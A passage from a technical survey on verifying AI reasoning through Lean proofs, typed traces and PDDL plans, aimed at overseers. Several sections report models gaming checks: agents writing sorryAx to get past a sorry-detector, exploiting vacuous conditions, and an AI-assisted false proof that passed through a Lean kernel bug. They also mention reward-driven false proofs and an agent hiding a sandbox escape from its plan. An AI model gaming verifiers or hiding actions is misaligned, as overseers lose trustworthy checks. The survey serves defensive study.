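| Claude Opus 4.5 | Up to 16 attempts with error messages | 27.1% | 53 million | $1,891 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 32 separate attempts | 20.5% | 643 million | $1,989 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Up to 16 attempts with error messages | 27.9% | 247 million | $792 |
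| Gemini Flash 3 | As above, with library search | 30.3% | 257 million | $967 |

Gemini solved more of the gaps when given error messages, at less than half the total cost. The cost per solved gap fell from about $9.70 to $2.80.

Gemini averaged about 20,000 tokens per attempt across 32,000 attempts. That is far more than most of these gaps need, so most of it was presumably prose. GPT-5.2 averaged about 260 tokens per attempt, which leaves room for little besides Lean, and it solved fewer gaps. These are different models, so their results don't establish that prose made the difference.

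Error messages don't help every model. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 50 problems from each of two benchmarks. On miniCTX, where proofs depend on definitions earlier in the file, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 22 points higher with error messages than with separate attempts. Gemini 3 Flash, which had gained from them in SorryDB, scored 24 points lower. Klingner and colleagues suspect that some models lose track of earlier mistakes when the messages are long. They also found that many of Opus's failures contained `sorry` or an equivalent command, which at least shows an overseer where the proof is incomplete.

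### What changed in autumn 2026

Newer models outperform the ones in these tests. Asher and colleagues note that by September 2026, several systems had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems in Lean. Taylor recalls that in February, it was hard to get a model to translate a research paper into Lean, and the code was extremely poor. By November, more than a dozen mathematicians in Taylor's community had verified papers this way.

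The results had also become much bigger. Kevin Buzzard (2026) reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a post on the Xena blog, that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Anthropic has produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI is now remarkably good at proving theorems both in prose and in Lean.

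CAM-Bench's 11.70% therefore doesn't show what the best systems can do today. Writing in Lean still seems to take extra work, though. More than half of OpenAI's papers came without Lean code, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published before finishing some of the translations.

### What "checked in Lean" establishes

A sign error has since forced the retraction of three OpenAI papers, none of which came with Lean code. The kernel is very good at catching this sort of mistake. But "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to, and Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly if AI wrote it:

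1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard shows how a statement can go wrong with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem about natural numbers. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and compiles. Someone would eventually notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but other mistakes make a statement easier to prove. In Asher and colleagues' project, one proposition had a condition that nothing can satisfy, and an agent used that fact to prove it.

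Among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

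Compiling the code can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also kept the code in a sandbox, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles.

Code that compiles may still not prove the theorem as stated. It may contain `sorry` or an added axiom, or it may change Lean's notation so that the statement no longer means what it appears to mean. Models do use such shortcuts. Letson and colleagues used a script to check whether a proof had removed the `sorry`, and some of their agents got past the check by writing `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference advises users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs like malicious ones.

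Buzzard expects OpenAI's code to pass these tests, but in November 2026 nobody had yet run all of them on many of the papers.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of numbers. It contained no `sorry`, but the kernel accepted it only because of a kernel bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, from which any theorem follows, and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gives this account in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

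The bug concerned data types that contain collections of themselves, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. To handle such a type, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary one. If the original type had a parameter that none of its data used, the parameter disappeared at this point and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it, so an expression of the wrong type could get through. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the error. Only a metaprogram, which is code that writes Lean code, could trigger it, by sending the definition directly to the kernel.

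The main alternative to Lean's official kernel is nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but a version from the week before also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had only just fixed. That version happened to accept the part of the proof that the kernel failed to inspect. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

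A week earlier the developers had fixed another such bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out.

An honest attempt at a proof is very unlikely to trigger a bug like Kumar's. The danger is greater when developers train a model by rewarding it for proofs that the kernel accepts, because a false proof that passes earns the same reward as a valid one. An overseer who needs only ordinary proofs could also forbid the model to write metaprograms, which would have prevented it from triggering this bug.

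### Checking a proof from an untrusted model

Lean's developers recommend stricter checks the less one trusts the author of a proof.

| Check | What it does | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| `#print axioms` | Finds `sorry` and added axioms anywhere behind the theorem | That the authors didn't tamper with Lean |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that bypassed it the first time | The stored files and the meaning of the statement |
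| comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox, runs it through the kernel outside, and compares the theorem with a separate trusted statement | The kernel, the sandbox and the trusted statement |
| comparator with nanoda | Also runs the proof through a second kernel | That the two kernels don't have bugs that one proof can exploit together |

An axiom audit is quick, but it misses assumptions that are part of the theorem. Asher and colleagues' main theorem, the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, originally had the form "if this estimate holds, then the conjecture holds". Such a theorem passes the audit with only the three standard axioms, although the estimate still needs a proof. The theorem stated this condition explicitly, and another team later removed it by proving the estimate in Lean. A model could put such a condition somewhere less obvious, such as inside a definition.

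The comparator tool takes its trusted statement from a file that the prover can't change. *Updates* (2026), a post on the GasStationManager blog, recommends this kind of set-up to anyone using AI to translate mathematics into Lean. Klingner and colleagues similarly cut the proof out of each model's answer and pasted it under the original statement. Comparator's sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, permits only the three standard axioms and leaves off nanoda, the second kernel, which users have to turn on themselves.

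The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that Kumar's bug worked even against comparator, and advises keeping nanoda up to date as well. The reference's notes on a later release mention more than one kernel bug that could get past comparator unless the user adds an external checker.

Lean 4.36.0 makes this easier with the command `lake check --paranoid`, which runs a project's proofs through Lean's kernel and four others. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, from a website written by a language model, reports that all five accepted its 26 Lean files. It describes the other four as independently written, but according to the Lean Kernel Arena, one of them, lean4lean, comes directly from the official kernel's code and probably shares some of its bugs. De Moura confirms that Kumar's bug affected lean4lean. Agreement among these five kernels is therefore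 weaker evidence than agreement among five independent ones would be.

No matter how many kernels accept a proof, a person still has to read the trusted statement and the definitions it uses. In the van example, these are a few short lines. For Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, Buzzard estimates that the crucial definitions take up around 5,600 lines. They include the 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully.

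## Typed and semi-structured traces

Lean can check an argument only if all of it is written in Lean, and much of what a model has to work out, such as whether a rule applies to a particular patient, is hard to formalize. A typed intermediate representation is a compromise between English and formal proof. Each step has a name, a list of the earlier results it uses and a type for the result it produces, but some fields can hold ordinary English.

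### The van problem in typed steps

```
1   read      "a full tank of 9 litres"              -> tank: litres = 9
2   read      "A to B takes 4 litres"                -> a_to_b: litres = 4
3   read      "B to C takes 3"                       -> b_to_c: litres = 3
4   read      "C to A takes 5"                       -> c_to_a: litres = 5
5   read      "a fixed amount of 4 litres"           -> sold_at_b: litres = 4
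6   read      "three parcels"                        -> load: parcels = 3
7   add       a_to_b, b_to_c, c_to_a                 -> loop: litres = 12
8   judge     loop, tank, "one tank is not enough"   -> must_buy: yes_no = yes
9   subtract  tank, a_to_b                           -> reach_b: litres = 5
10  add       reach_b, sold_at_b                     -> leave_b: litres = 9
11  subtract  leave_b, b_to_c                        -> reach_c: litres = 6
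12  subtract  reach_c, c_to_a                        -> back_at_a: litres = 1
13  conclude  must_buy, load, back_at_a,
              "refuel at B, unload at C, return"     -> plan: text
```

Each step has an operation, its inputs, and a named output with a type and usually a value. A checker can confirm that the quoted words appear in the question, that every step uses only results from earlier steps, and that the sums are right. It can't check "one tank is not enough" in step 8. The model could have written that step as a comparison, `loop > tank`, which a program can evaluate, but the format doesn't require it.

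The rule for `add` and `subtract` is that all the quantities must have the same type. Suppose the model had written this for step 11:

`subtract  leave_b, load  -> reach_c: litres = 6`

The trace subtracts the three parcels instead of the 3 litres for the road from B to C. The arithmetic and the final answer are still correct because both numbers are 3. An ordinary Python program would run despite the mistake, but the type check rejects it because parcels are not litres.

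Now suppose the model had written this for step 10:

`add  tank, sold_at_b  -> leave_b: litres = 13`

The step leaves out the 4 litres that the van burned on the way to B, so it puts 13 litres in a 9-litre tank. The type check accepts the step because both inputs are in litres and 9 + 4 is 13. Finer types can help with some mistakes. If fuel bought and fuel burned had different types, the checker could reject a step that adds `a_to_b` instead of `sold_at_b`, a mistake that doesn't affect the sum here because both are 4. But to reject the 13 litres, the checker needs a rule about the size of the tank.

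### Traces that look like Python but never run

*Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) introduced a format of this kind called Program Trace Prompting. The prompt lists a program's functions, each with a description and the types of its inputs and output, but includes none of the code. It also gives a few examples of what the program would print as it ran. The model then writes the printout for a new question. In one task, the function `sport_for` takes a phrase such as "scored a touchdown" and returns "American football". A language model can usually supply the answer, although nobody could write that function in plain Python for every possible phrase.

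On 23 varied tasks, a Claude Sonnet model from 2024 averaged 86.4% with this format and 85.5% with a chain of thought. The format was significantly better than a chain of thought on three tasks and significantly worse on two. In 98.6% of the function calls, the inputs and outputs had the declared types. Four smaller open models, tested on six of the tasks, scored 9 to 13 points lower with the format.

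Declared inputs also make it possible to run one step by itself. The model writes each step with the whole trace in its context, so a step that lists `leave_b` and `b_to_c` as its inputs might depend on something else. Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if its output depends only on its declared inputs. They tested this automatically and found that most steps were modular. They could also attribute most wrong answers to a particular faulty step. In the other cases, every step was correct but the model had followed the wrong procedure.

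When Gao and colleagues removed the interpreter in 2022, Codex did far worse with programs than with prose. These traces have no interpreter either, but accuracy held up, probably because the model writes down the value each step returns and can use it in the next step. Codex had to give a result straight after writing the program.

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write such traces without examples in the prompt. They first trained it on traces that Claude models had written in the format, then used reinforcement learning with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping to the format. The steps in the resulting traces are very small. One training example, about the free seats in an auditorium, calls a function named `simplify_equation` six times to get from the equation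 to 250.

For comparison, they trained the same base model in the same two stages to reason in prose. These are some of the results:

| Test | Prose | Semi-structured |
|---|---|---|
| Medical formulas | 75.9% | 83.6% |
| Medical rules | 38.4% | 43.2% |
| PubMedQA (questions about medical research) | 71.4% | 76.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 77.0% | 75.2% |
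| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.4% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten tests | 59.1% | 59.9% |

On average, the format did not lower accuracy. It helped most on the medical calculations, where the model has to follow a procedure given in the prompt. The loss on GPQA was eight questions out of 198, which could be chance. The comparison is imperfect because many of the prose examples came from the datasets' own worked solutions rather than from Claude.

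Leng and colleagues also emphasise their lead over other models of similar size on the kinds of task they trained for (73.2%, against 64.4% for the best of the others). Their prose model scored 70.5% on these tasks, so most of that lead comes from the training, not the format. Neither of their models is a strong reasoner by current standards. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, both scored about 12%, while a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought scored 53.4%.

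### Auditing the steps

Leng and colleagues wanted the format mainly so that programs could check the traces. In their medical tasks, the model reads a patient's notes and calculates a score using a formula or a list of rules. One function extracts the rules from the prompt, and another evaluates a single rule. If the first returns four rules and the trace contains only three evaluations, a script can detect by counting that the model skipped one. Leng and colleagues call such checks structured audits and wrote them by hand for each task.

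On the rules task, 14% of traces didn't have exactly one evaluation step per rule. The model got 21% of those questions right, compared with 47% when the counts matched. In 20% of traces, it added up the results of the rules incorrectly, and it got 26% of those questions right, compared with 48% otherwise. A failed audit is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer, but more than half of the traces that passed these audits still led to wrong answers, so passing is a poor reason to trust one. The audits check that a step is labeled as evaluating a rule, not that the evaluation is correct. An untrained version of the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hardly ever failed the audits on this task when given examples to imitate, yet it got only 31% of the answers right.

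On the formulas task, an audit of the arithmetic did not help identify wrong answers. It failed 49% of the traces, but the model's answer was right in 84% of the traces that failed and 83% of those that passed. Rounding probably explains this, because the audit required each simplified expression to equal the original exactly, while the benchmark accepts any answer close enough to the target. Some traces might also contain real slips that didn't affect the answer, and the published figures don't separate these from rounding. Either way, a developer who rejected every trace that failed this audit would discard about half of them and gain no accuracy. Developers need to test audits against known answers before relying on them, and this one probably needs a tolerance for rounding.

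Typicality audits use a statistical model instead of hand-written rules. They reduce each trace to the names of its steps in order, such as `get_data`, `convert_units`, `evaluate_rule`, and fit the model to many such sequences. The audit then flags sequences to which the model assigns a low probability. On the formulas task, 72% of answers were right in the least typical third of traces, compared with 97% in the most typical third. On the rules task, the figures were 32% and 57%.

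A statistical model that ignored the order of the steps did about as well as the ones that used it, so the audit may not be detecting much about the structure of the reasoning. Length could be a confound, since longer sequences are usually less probable and problems that need more steps are usually harder. Richardson, Feng and colleagues describe a similar problem with scoring a chain of thought by its likelihood in *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*. In their example, a model gives three steps for why a sea kayak won't fit in a normal car and two steps for why it will. The steps against are slightly more probable on average, but the argument in favour gets a higher overall probability because fewer step probabilities are multiplied together.

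Unusual traces aren't always less accurate. On the rules task, Claude Sonnet 3.5's most typical traces were right less often than its least typical ones (33% against 47% with one of the statistical models), though this could be chance. Typicality is useful for deciding which traces a person should read first, but low typicality is weak evidence that a particular trace is wrong.

### Translating prose into typed steps

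A model that already reasons in prose doesn't have to learn a new format if another model translates its trace. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, presented a system that does this at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Their language has four kinds of step:

- `COMPUTE` contains an expression that a program evaluates.
- `ASSUME` brings in a premise.
- `DEDUCE` draws a conclusion by a named rule, such as "if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true". There is also a catch-all rule for deductions that fit none of the others.
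- `CONCLUDE` gives the answer.

The translation has two stages. First, a model reads only the question and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. Then a model uses that list to translate the reasoning trace. The stages are separate because a model that had seen the reasoning might leave out a constraint that the reasoning broke. For the van, the first stage should produce the constraint `0 <= fuel <= 9`, which must hold after every step. The checker would then reject the step that left 13 litres in the tank. It would still accept a step that added `a_to_b` instead of `sold_at_b`, because the expression is correct and the tank holds 9 litres.

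A program checks the references between steps, the computations and any constraints in mathematical form. A language model judges the deductions, the remaining constraints and whether the conclusion follows. If any check fails, the original model gets a message identifying the failed step and tries again, up to five times.

With a Qwen reasoning model in every role, accuracy on 30 problems from AIME 2025 rose from 83.3% to 90.0%, a gain of two problems. Success at guiding a robot through a grid rose from 60.3% to 89.3%. On CLUTRR, where the model works out family relationships from a story, accuracy rose from 36% to 70%, but a simpler method in which the model asked itself checking questions also reached 70%.

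Zhong and colleagues then replaced the fixed checks with more model judgement. The system solved two fewer AIME problems, and its accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points on medium and large grids but hardly changed on small grids or CLUTRR. Much of the improvement in these tests therefore seems to come from the structure and the repeated attempts, though fixed checks seem to matter more in long plans. In a separate test on school mathematics, the whole system accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones, so its approval does not prove that a solution is correct.

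*VeriCoT* (2025) describes a stricter way to check deductions, which translates each prose step into first-order logic and uses the solver Z3 to test whether the step follows from what came before or contradicts it. Steps that can't be expressed in the logic are labeled "untranslatable", so the overseer knows which parts haven't been checked. However, the method also infers premises from the question and any accompanying document to support the steps, so the argument that passes may be more complete than the one the model wrote.

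Any translator can cause this problem. The English trace for the van leaves out the fuel level on leaving B, which is 9 litres, but a typed version needs that number to calculate the level at C. A helpful translator will add it, and the typed trace will then pass every check, hiding the gap in the original.

### How much of a trace can be typed

*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) applies the idea behind Lean, that a proof is a program with the right type, to school mathematics. GPT-5 writes each solution as a list of premises and operations in which each number has a unit, such as dollars or a plain count. A program links the steps into a graph, checks the units, and checks whether a path of valid steps leads from the premises to the answer. The system takes a vote among the solutions that pass and gives no answer if none do.

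Perrier tried two standards for traces. The relaxed one requires a complete path and at least 30% of steps with valid inputs. The strict one raises the 30% threshold to 80%, requires correct units in 80% of the arithmetic, and adds a consistency check. A trace can therefore meet the strict standard and still contain type errors, whereas Lean rejects a trace with even one.

The reported accuracy on 199 questions is 69.8% under the relaxed standard and 54.3% under the strict one. These figures mostly reflect how often the system answered, since 139 of its 140 answers were right under the relaxed standard and 108 of 112 under the strict one. Perrier mainly compares the system with GPT-5 answering without any written reasoning, which scored 19.6%, so part of the 50-point gain could come from writing out the steps rather than from typing them. When Perrier removed one part of the system at a time,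 accuracy under the relaxed standard fell to 41.2% without type checking, 52.3% without the requirement for a complete path, and 35.7% when every solution could vote. Type checking therefore seems to account for a good part of the gain, but not all of it.

The type checks separate good traces from bad ones. Of the individual solutions that met the strict standard, 91.6% were right, compared with 42.4% of those that didn't. But 291 correct solutions, or 38% of all the correct ones, didn't meet the standard. Perrier says around 40–60% of correct answers have a completely typed argument, and attributes the limit to implicit steps and leaps of common sense.

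Some steps fail type checking even though their reasoning is correct. In one of Perrier's examples, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. GPT-5 correctly subtracted 60 from 500 but had labelled the 60 as a count, so the step failed. The type system also forbids dividing by an amount of money, which would rule out working out how many $5 tickets someone can buy with $20.

Perrier's figure is probably too high for ordinary traces, because the questions were easy arithmetic and GPT-5 was told to write in the typed format. When Perrier compared the typed programs with prose chains of thought, every operation in the program matched a line of the prose in only 43% of cases.

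In VeryTrace, the share of steps a program could check depended on the subject. A program could check 80.7% of the computation steps on AIME, but only 2.8% on the family stories. For constraints, the shares were 10.8% and 0.8%. A language model checked all the deductions. Types are therefore most useful in traces that are mainly about quantities or changes of state. A developer can also write a family story as typed steps, but a language model will still do nearly all the checking.

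Perrier calls an accepted trace a certificate of "computational faithfulness" but concedes that the trace may not be what caused the model to give its answer.

### Structured records for security reviews

A format designed for one job can have much more specific rules. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a system for models that look for security flaws in C and C++ code. One such flaw is use-after-free, in which a program uses a piece of memory after releasing it. In the paper's opening example, a model correctly reported this flaw but gave the wrong location. A misleading comment led it to identify the function `cache_remove` as releasing the memory, which that function did not do. The real mistake came a few lines later, so a developer who trusted the explanation would have fixed the wrong line.

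VERA makes the model fill in a record with four parts: the relevant variables and operations, each change of state along each path through the code, a finding for each type of flaw, and the verdict. To blame `cache_remove`, the model has to write that the memory went from "allocated" to "freed" at that line. A program can then check the code and find that nothing there frees the memory. Five of VERA's eight checks are entirely mechanical. The other three use a language model at least partly, for example to look for unsupported assumptions.

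Hu and colleagues tested the checks by inserting known errors into records. The checks for changes of state, references to undeclared paths, and contradictions between findings and verdict caught all the errors they targeted, with very few false alarms. The check for missing or invented variables and operations caught 53–68%. How well the check for unsupported assumptions worked depended on the judge, and with GPT-4.1 it caught only 20–47%.

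Hu and colleagues then ran the mechanical checks on real records from six models. Records with correct verdicts contained about as many errors as records with incorrect ones; 39% of each group had an error in the changes of state. They conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. This may be partly because the verdicts were not much better than guesses. In a preliminary test on pairs of flawed and repaired functions, four models (two of them also among the six) got 46–60% right, where chance is 50%. There is no reason to expect better reasoning behind a verdict that is right by luck. In Leng and colleagues' rules task, by contrast, failed audits were associated with wrong answers.

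Hu and colleagues also report that a language model judging free-form explanations found no error in 87% of the cases where VERA's mechanical checks found one. This figure somewhat overstates VERA's advantage, because the judge was given prose while VERA checked records, and some errors, such as a reference to an undeclared path, can occur only in a record. Still, the `cache_remove` error was a real mistake about the code, and the judge missed it because it relied on the same misleading comment.

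VERA can check only what the model writes down, so it can find fewer errors when a model fills in less. Hu and colleagues saw this with some smaller models. The check for missing operations partly makes up for this, because it compares the record with the code. The van problem comes as an English question, so a program would have no independent list to compare the record with.

Sparse records would become a bigger problem if passing the checks had consequences for the model. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose that an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) should not be able to save a memory or carry out a plan without a typed record of the claims, evidence and tests behind it, with a verdict. They have published the format but no performance results. An agent trained under this rule would have a reason to write records that pass, and leaving things out is one of the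 easiest ways to do that.

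## Traces written in planning languages

The typed step that put 13 litres in the van's 9-litre tank passed the type check because the format had no rule about the tank's size. A planning language attaches such rules to actions. The standard one is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues created in 1998 for a competition between planning programs. Its notation for numbers kept changing until Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, settled on a version for the 2002 competition. The van example needs that version because it tracks the amount of fuel as a number.

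### The van problem in PDDL

A PDDL description has two files. The domain file lists the types of object, the facts that can hold about them, and the actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. These are the van's actions:

```lisp
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to - town)
  :precondition (and (van-at ?from) (road ?from ?to)
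                     (>= (fuel) (needs ?from ?to)))
  :effect (and (not (van-at ?from)) (van-at ?to)
               (decrease (fuel) (needs ?from ?to))))

(:action refuel
  :parameters (?t - town)
  :precondition (and (van-at ?t) (pump-at ?t)
                     (<= (+ (fuel) (amount-sold)) (tank-size)))
  :effect (increase (fuel) (amount-sold)))

(:action unload
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?t - town)
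  :precondition (and (van-at ?t) (in-van ?p))
  :effect (and (not (in-van ?p)) (parcel-at ?p ?t)))
```

Names with a question mark are variables, so `drive` applies to any pair of towns. PDDL puts the operator first, so `(>= (fuel) (needs ?from ?to))` means the tank holds at least as much fuel as the road requires. The last precondition of `refuel` is that the tank has room for all the fuel the van has to buy.

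The problem file describes one particular case by its objects, initial state and goal:

```lisp
(:objects a b c - town  p1 p2 p3 - parcel)
(:init (van-at a) (in-van p1) (in-van p2) (in-van p3)
       (road a b) (road b c) (road c a) (pump-at b)
       (= (fuel) 9) (= (tank-size) 9) (= (amount-sold) 4)
       (= (needs a b) 4) (= (needs b c) 3) (= (needs c a) 5))
(:goal (and (parcel-at p1 c) (parcel-at p2 c) (parcel-at p3 c)
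            (van-at a)))
```

Any fact missing from the initial state counts as false. The file lists no road from B to A, so the van can't drive that way.

### How a validator checks a plan

A plan is a list of actions. Starting from the initial state, a validator checks each action's preconditions and applies its effects to get the next state. After the last action, it checks whether the final state satisfies the goal.

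| Action | What the validator tests | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `drive a b` | Van at A, road from A to B, 9 ≥ 4 | Van at B, 5 litres |
| `refuel b` | Van at B, pump at B, 5 + 4 ≤ 9 | Van at B, 9 litres |
| `drive b c` | Van at B, road from B to C, 9 ≥ 3 | Van at C, 6 litres |
| `unload p1 c`, then `p2` and `p3` | Van at C, parcel in van | Parcels at C |
| `drive c a` | Van at C, road from C to A, 6 ≥ 5 | Van at A, 1 litre |

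Without `refuel b`, every action before the last still works, but the van reaches C with 2 litres. The first failed precondition is `(>= (fuel) (needs c a))`, because 2 is less than 5. If the plan contains `refuel b` twice in a row, the second fails because 9 + 4 is more than 9. The rule about the tank appears once, in the domain file, and the validator applies it to every plan.

Most of the studies below use a validator called VAL. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) distinguishes an executable plan, in which every action's preconditions hold, from a valid one, which also reaches the goal. A plan that leaves one parcel in the van is executable but not valid. When a precondition fails, VAL can report which part failed and the current values of the numbers in it. It doesn't work out which action would fix the problem, so it would report that the van needs more fuel at C but not that the van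 should have bought some at B.

### Leaving the search to a planner

A language model can use PDDL in two ways. It can describe the problem and let a planner, a program that searches for plans, solve it, or it can write the plan itself and let a validator check it.

In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write only the problem file. A human expert supplied the domain file, and the planner Fast Downward searched for a plan. They tried 20 tasks in each of seven robot domains. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm restacks blocks, the system solved 90% of the tasks, compared with at most 30% when GPT-4 wrote the plan. In a cocktail-mixing domain, the system solved every task and GPT-4 alone solved none. Neither solved any of the tasks about painting floor tiles. Most of the system's failures came from mistakes in the problem files, such as leaving out which tiles are connected. When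 GPT-4 had no example file to imitate, the system solved no tasks in any domain.

Newer systems write the domain file too. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), an agent gets an English description that names the actions but doesn't give their preconditions or effects. The agent writes both files, and it can check their syntax, run the planner, and have a second model compare the resulting plan with the description. Laule and colleagues tested each finished plan in a simulator whose rules the agent had never seen. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, the system solved 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with 74.5% when the same model wrote plans directly with a chain of thought. Two earlier PDDL-writing systems solved 45.3% and 34.9%, mostly because they often produced files with invalid syntax. So writing PDDL helped only when the model could keep correcting its files. None of these problems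 involved quantities such as the van's fuel.

The advantage of a planner grows with the size of the problem. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, gave models the domain file and a Blocksworld problem in English. With 30 blocks, none of the three models solved more than 20% of the problems by writing plans directly. When Gemini 3 Flash instead wrote problem files for a planner, it scored 100% on problems with up to 100 blocks. But the planner ran out of time on the bigger problems, so Jiang and colleagues counted a correct problem file as a solved problem.

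Even writing the problem file is hard when a short description stands for a huge number of facts, as when one sentence puts every even-numbered block out of 10,000 into the same stack. For such cases, Jiang and colleagues had the model write a Python program that generates the file. This was more accurate in nearly all the domains they tried, and the amount of reasoning stayed about the same as the problems grew. It should also help overseers, who can read a short program instead of thousands of generated lines.

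The model is supposed to leave the search to the planner, but reasoning models often search in English first, as they did on the scheduling tasks. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, found some of this searching in 85% of 2,000 chains of thought. It was rarest when models wrote PDDL, appearing in 51% of the chains and taking up about 4% of the text on average. Models searched much more when they had to write Python for the same Blocksworld problems. The comparison somewhat favours PDDL, because the PDDL prompt already contained a correct problem file. Across all the languages, in 9% of the programs that ran, at least part of the answer came from the chain of thought, along with any mistakes in it.

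### Letting the model write the plan

When the model writes the plan, it can also write the state before and after each action. One step for the van would be "at B with 5 litres; refuel; at B with 9 litres". A validator can check such a step without using the others.

Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, trained models to reason like this with a method they call PDDL-Instruct. They first trained each model on correct and incorrect plans, with explanations of why each action worked or failed. The model then wrote its own plans state by state, VAL checked every step, and the results became material for further training, for up to 15 rounds. During the final test, the model got no feedback. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on 100 tasks of each kind:

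| Tasks | Before training | Explanations only | Full training, VAL reports only pass or fail | Full training, VAL gives reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28% | 78% | 89% | 94% |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 1% | 32% | 49% | 64% |
| Logistics | 11% | 23% | 72% | 79% |

Specific reasons helped most where the names gave the model no clues. GPT-4 improved by similar amounts. But even the best version of Llama failed more than a third of the tasks with misleading names, so a deployed system that relies on such a model still needs to run the validator. The training also covered only a simple part of PDDL, without durations or conditional effects.

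Verma and colleagues suggest that VAL's checks make the method robust against unfaithful reasoning. VAL catches steps that break the domain's rules but, like the other checkers, it can't detect whether the model wrote its steps after settling on the plan.

Large reasoning models now plan well without special training. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models the PDDL files for 360 new tasks in eight domains and checked their plans with the validator VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks without tools. The best of three classical planners, given up to half an hour per task, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some plans had more than 200 steps.

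Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld tasks in a set with up to 477 blocks, which seems to conflict with what Jiang and colleagues found. But Gemini 3.1 Pro is a stronger model than the ones they tested, and it received the whole problem in PDDL, with worked examples and a list of common mistakes, so it didn't have to translate anything from English.

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the names in the files with random strings. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but Gemini's score fell to 231 and GPT-5's to 152. As with the variable names in Python programs, the models were using English words that the checker ignores. The models also used far more computing power than the planners, which typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core. For problems already in PDDL, a planner is therefore still the more efficient choice wherever it succeeds.

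### Testing a plan before anything happens

A chain of thought may not mention what an agent will do next. A plan lists all the intended actions before the agent acts, and the validator computes every state in between. An overseer can therefore check the plan in advance for forbidden actions and states. Suppose the van's owner wants at least 2 litres in the tank at all times. The plan breaks this rule on the last leg, and the owner finds out before the van leaves A. If the owner adds the rule to the preconditions of `drive`, a planner will find no plan, and the owner will have to relax the rule or fit a bigger tank.

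Howey and colleagues used VAL in a similar way when planning operations for Beagle 2, a British Mars lander. The lander's activities drained the battery while its solar panels charged it, so the charge could fall too low partway through an activity even if it was fine at the beginning and end. VAL calculated the charge over time as a continuous curve and reported the intervals when it would be below the safe minimum, so people could change the plan.

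This protection works for an AI agent only if the agent has to follow the plan. An agent that intends to escape from its sandbox has no reason to list the escape among its actions. The software that carries out the actions should therefore refuse anything except the next step of the approved plan, and require a new plan if circumstances change.

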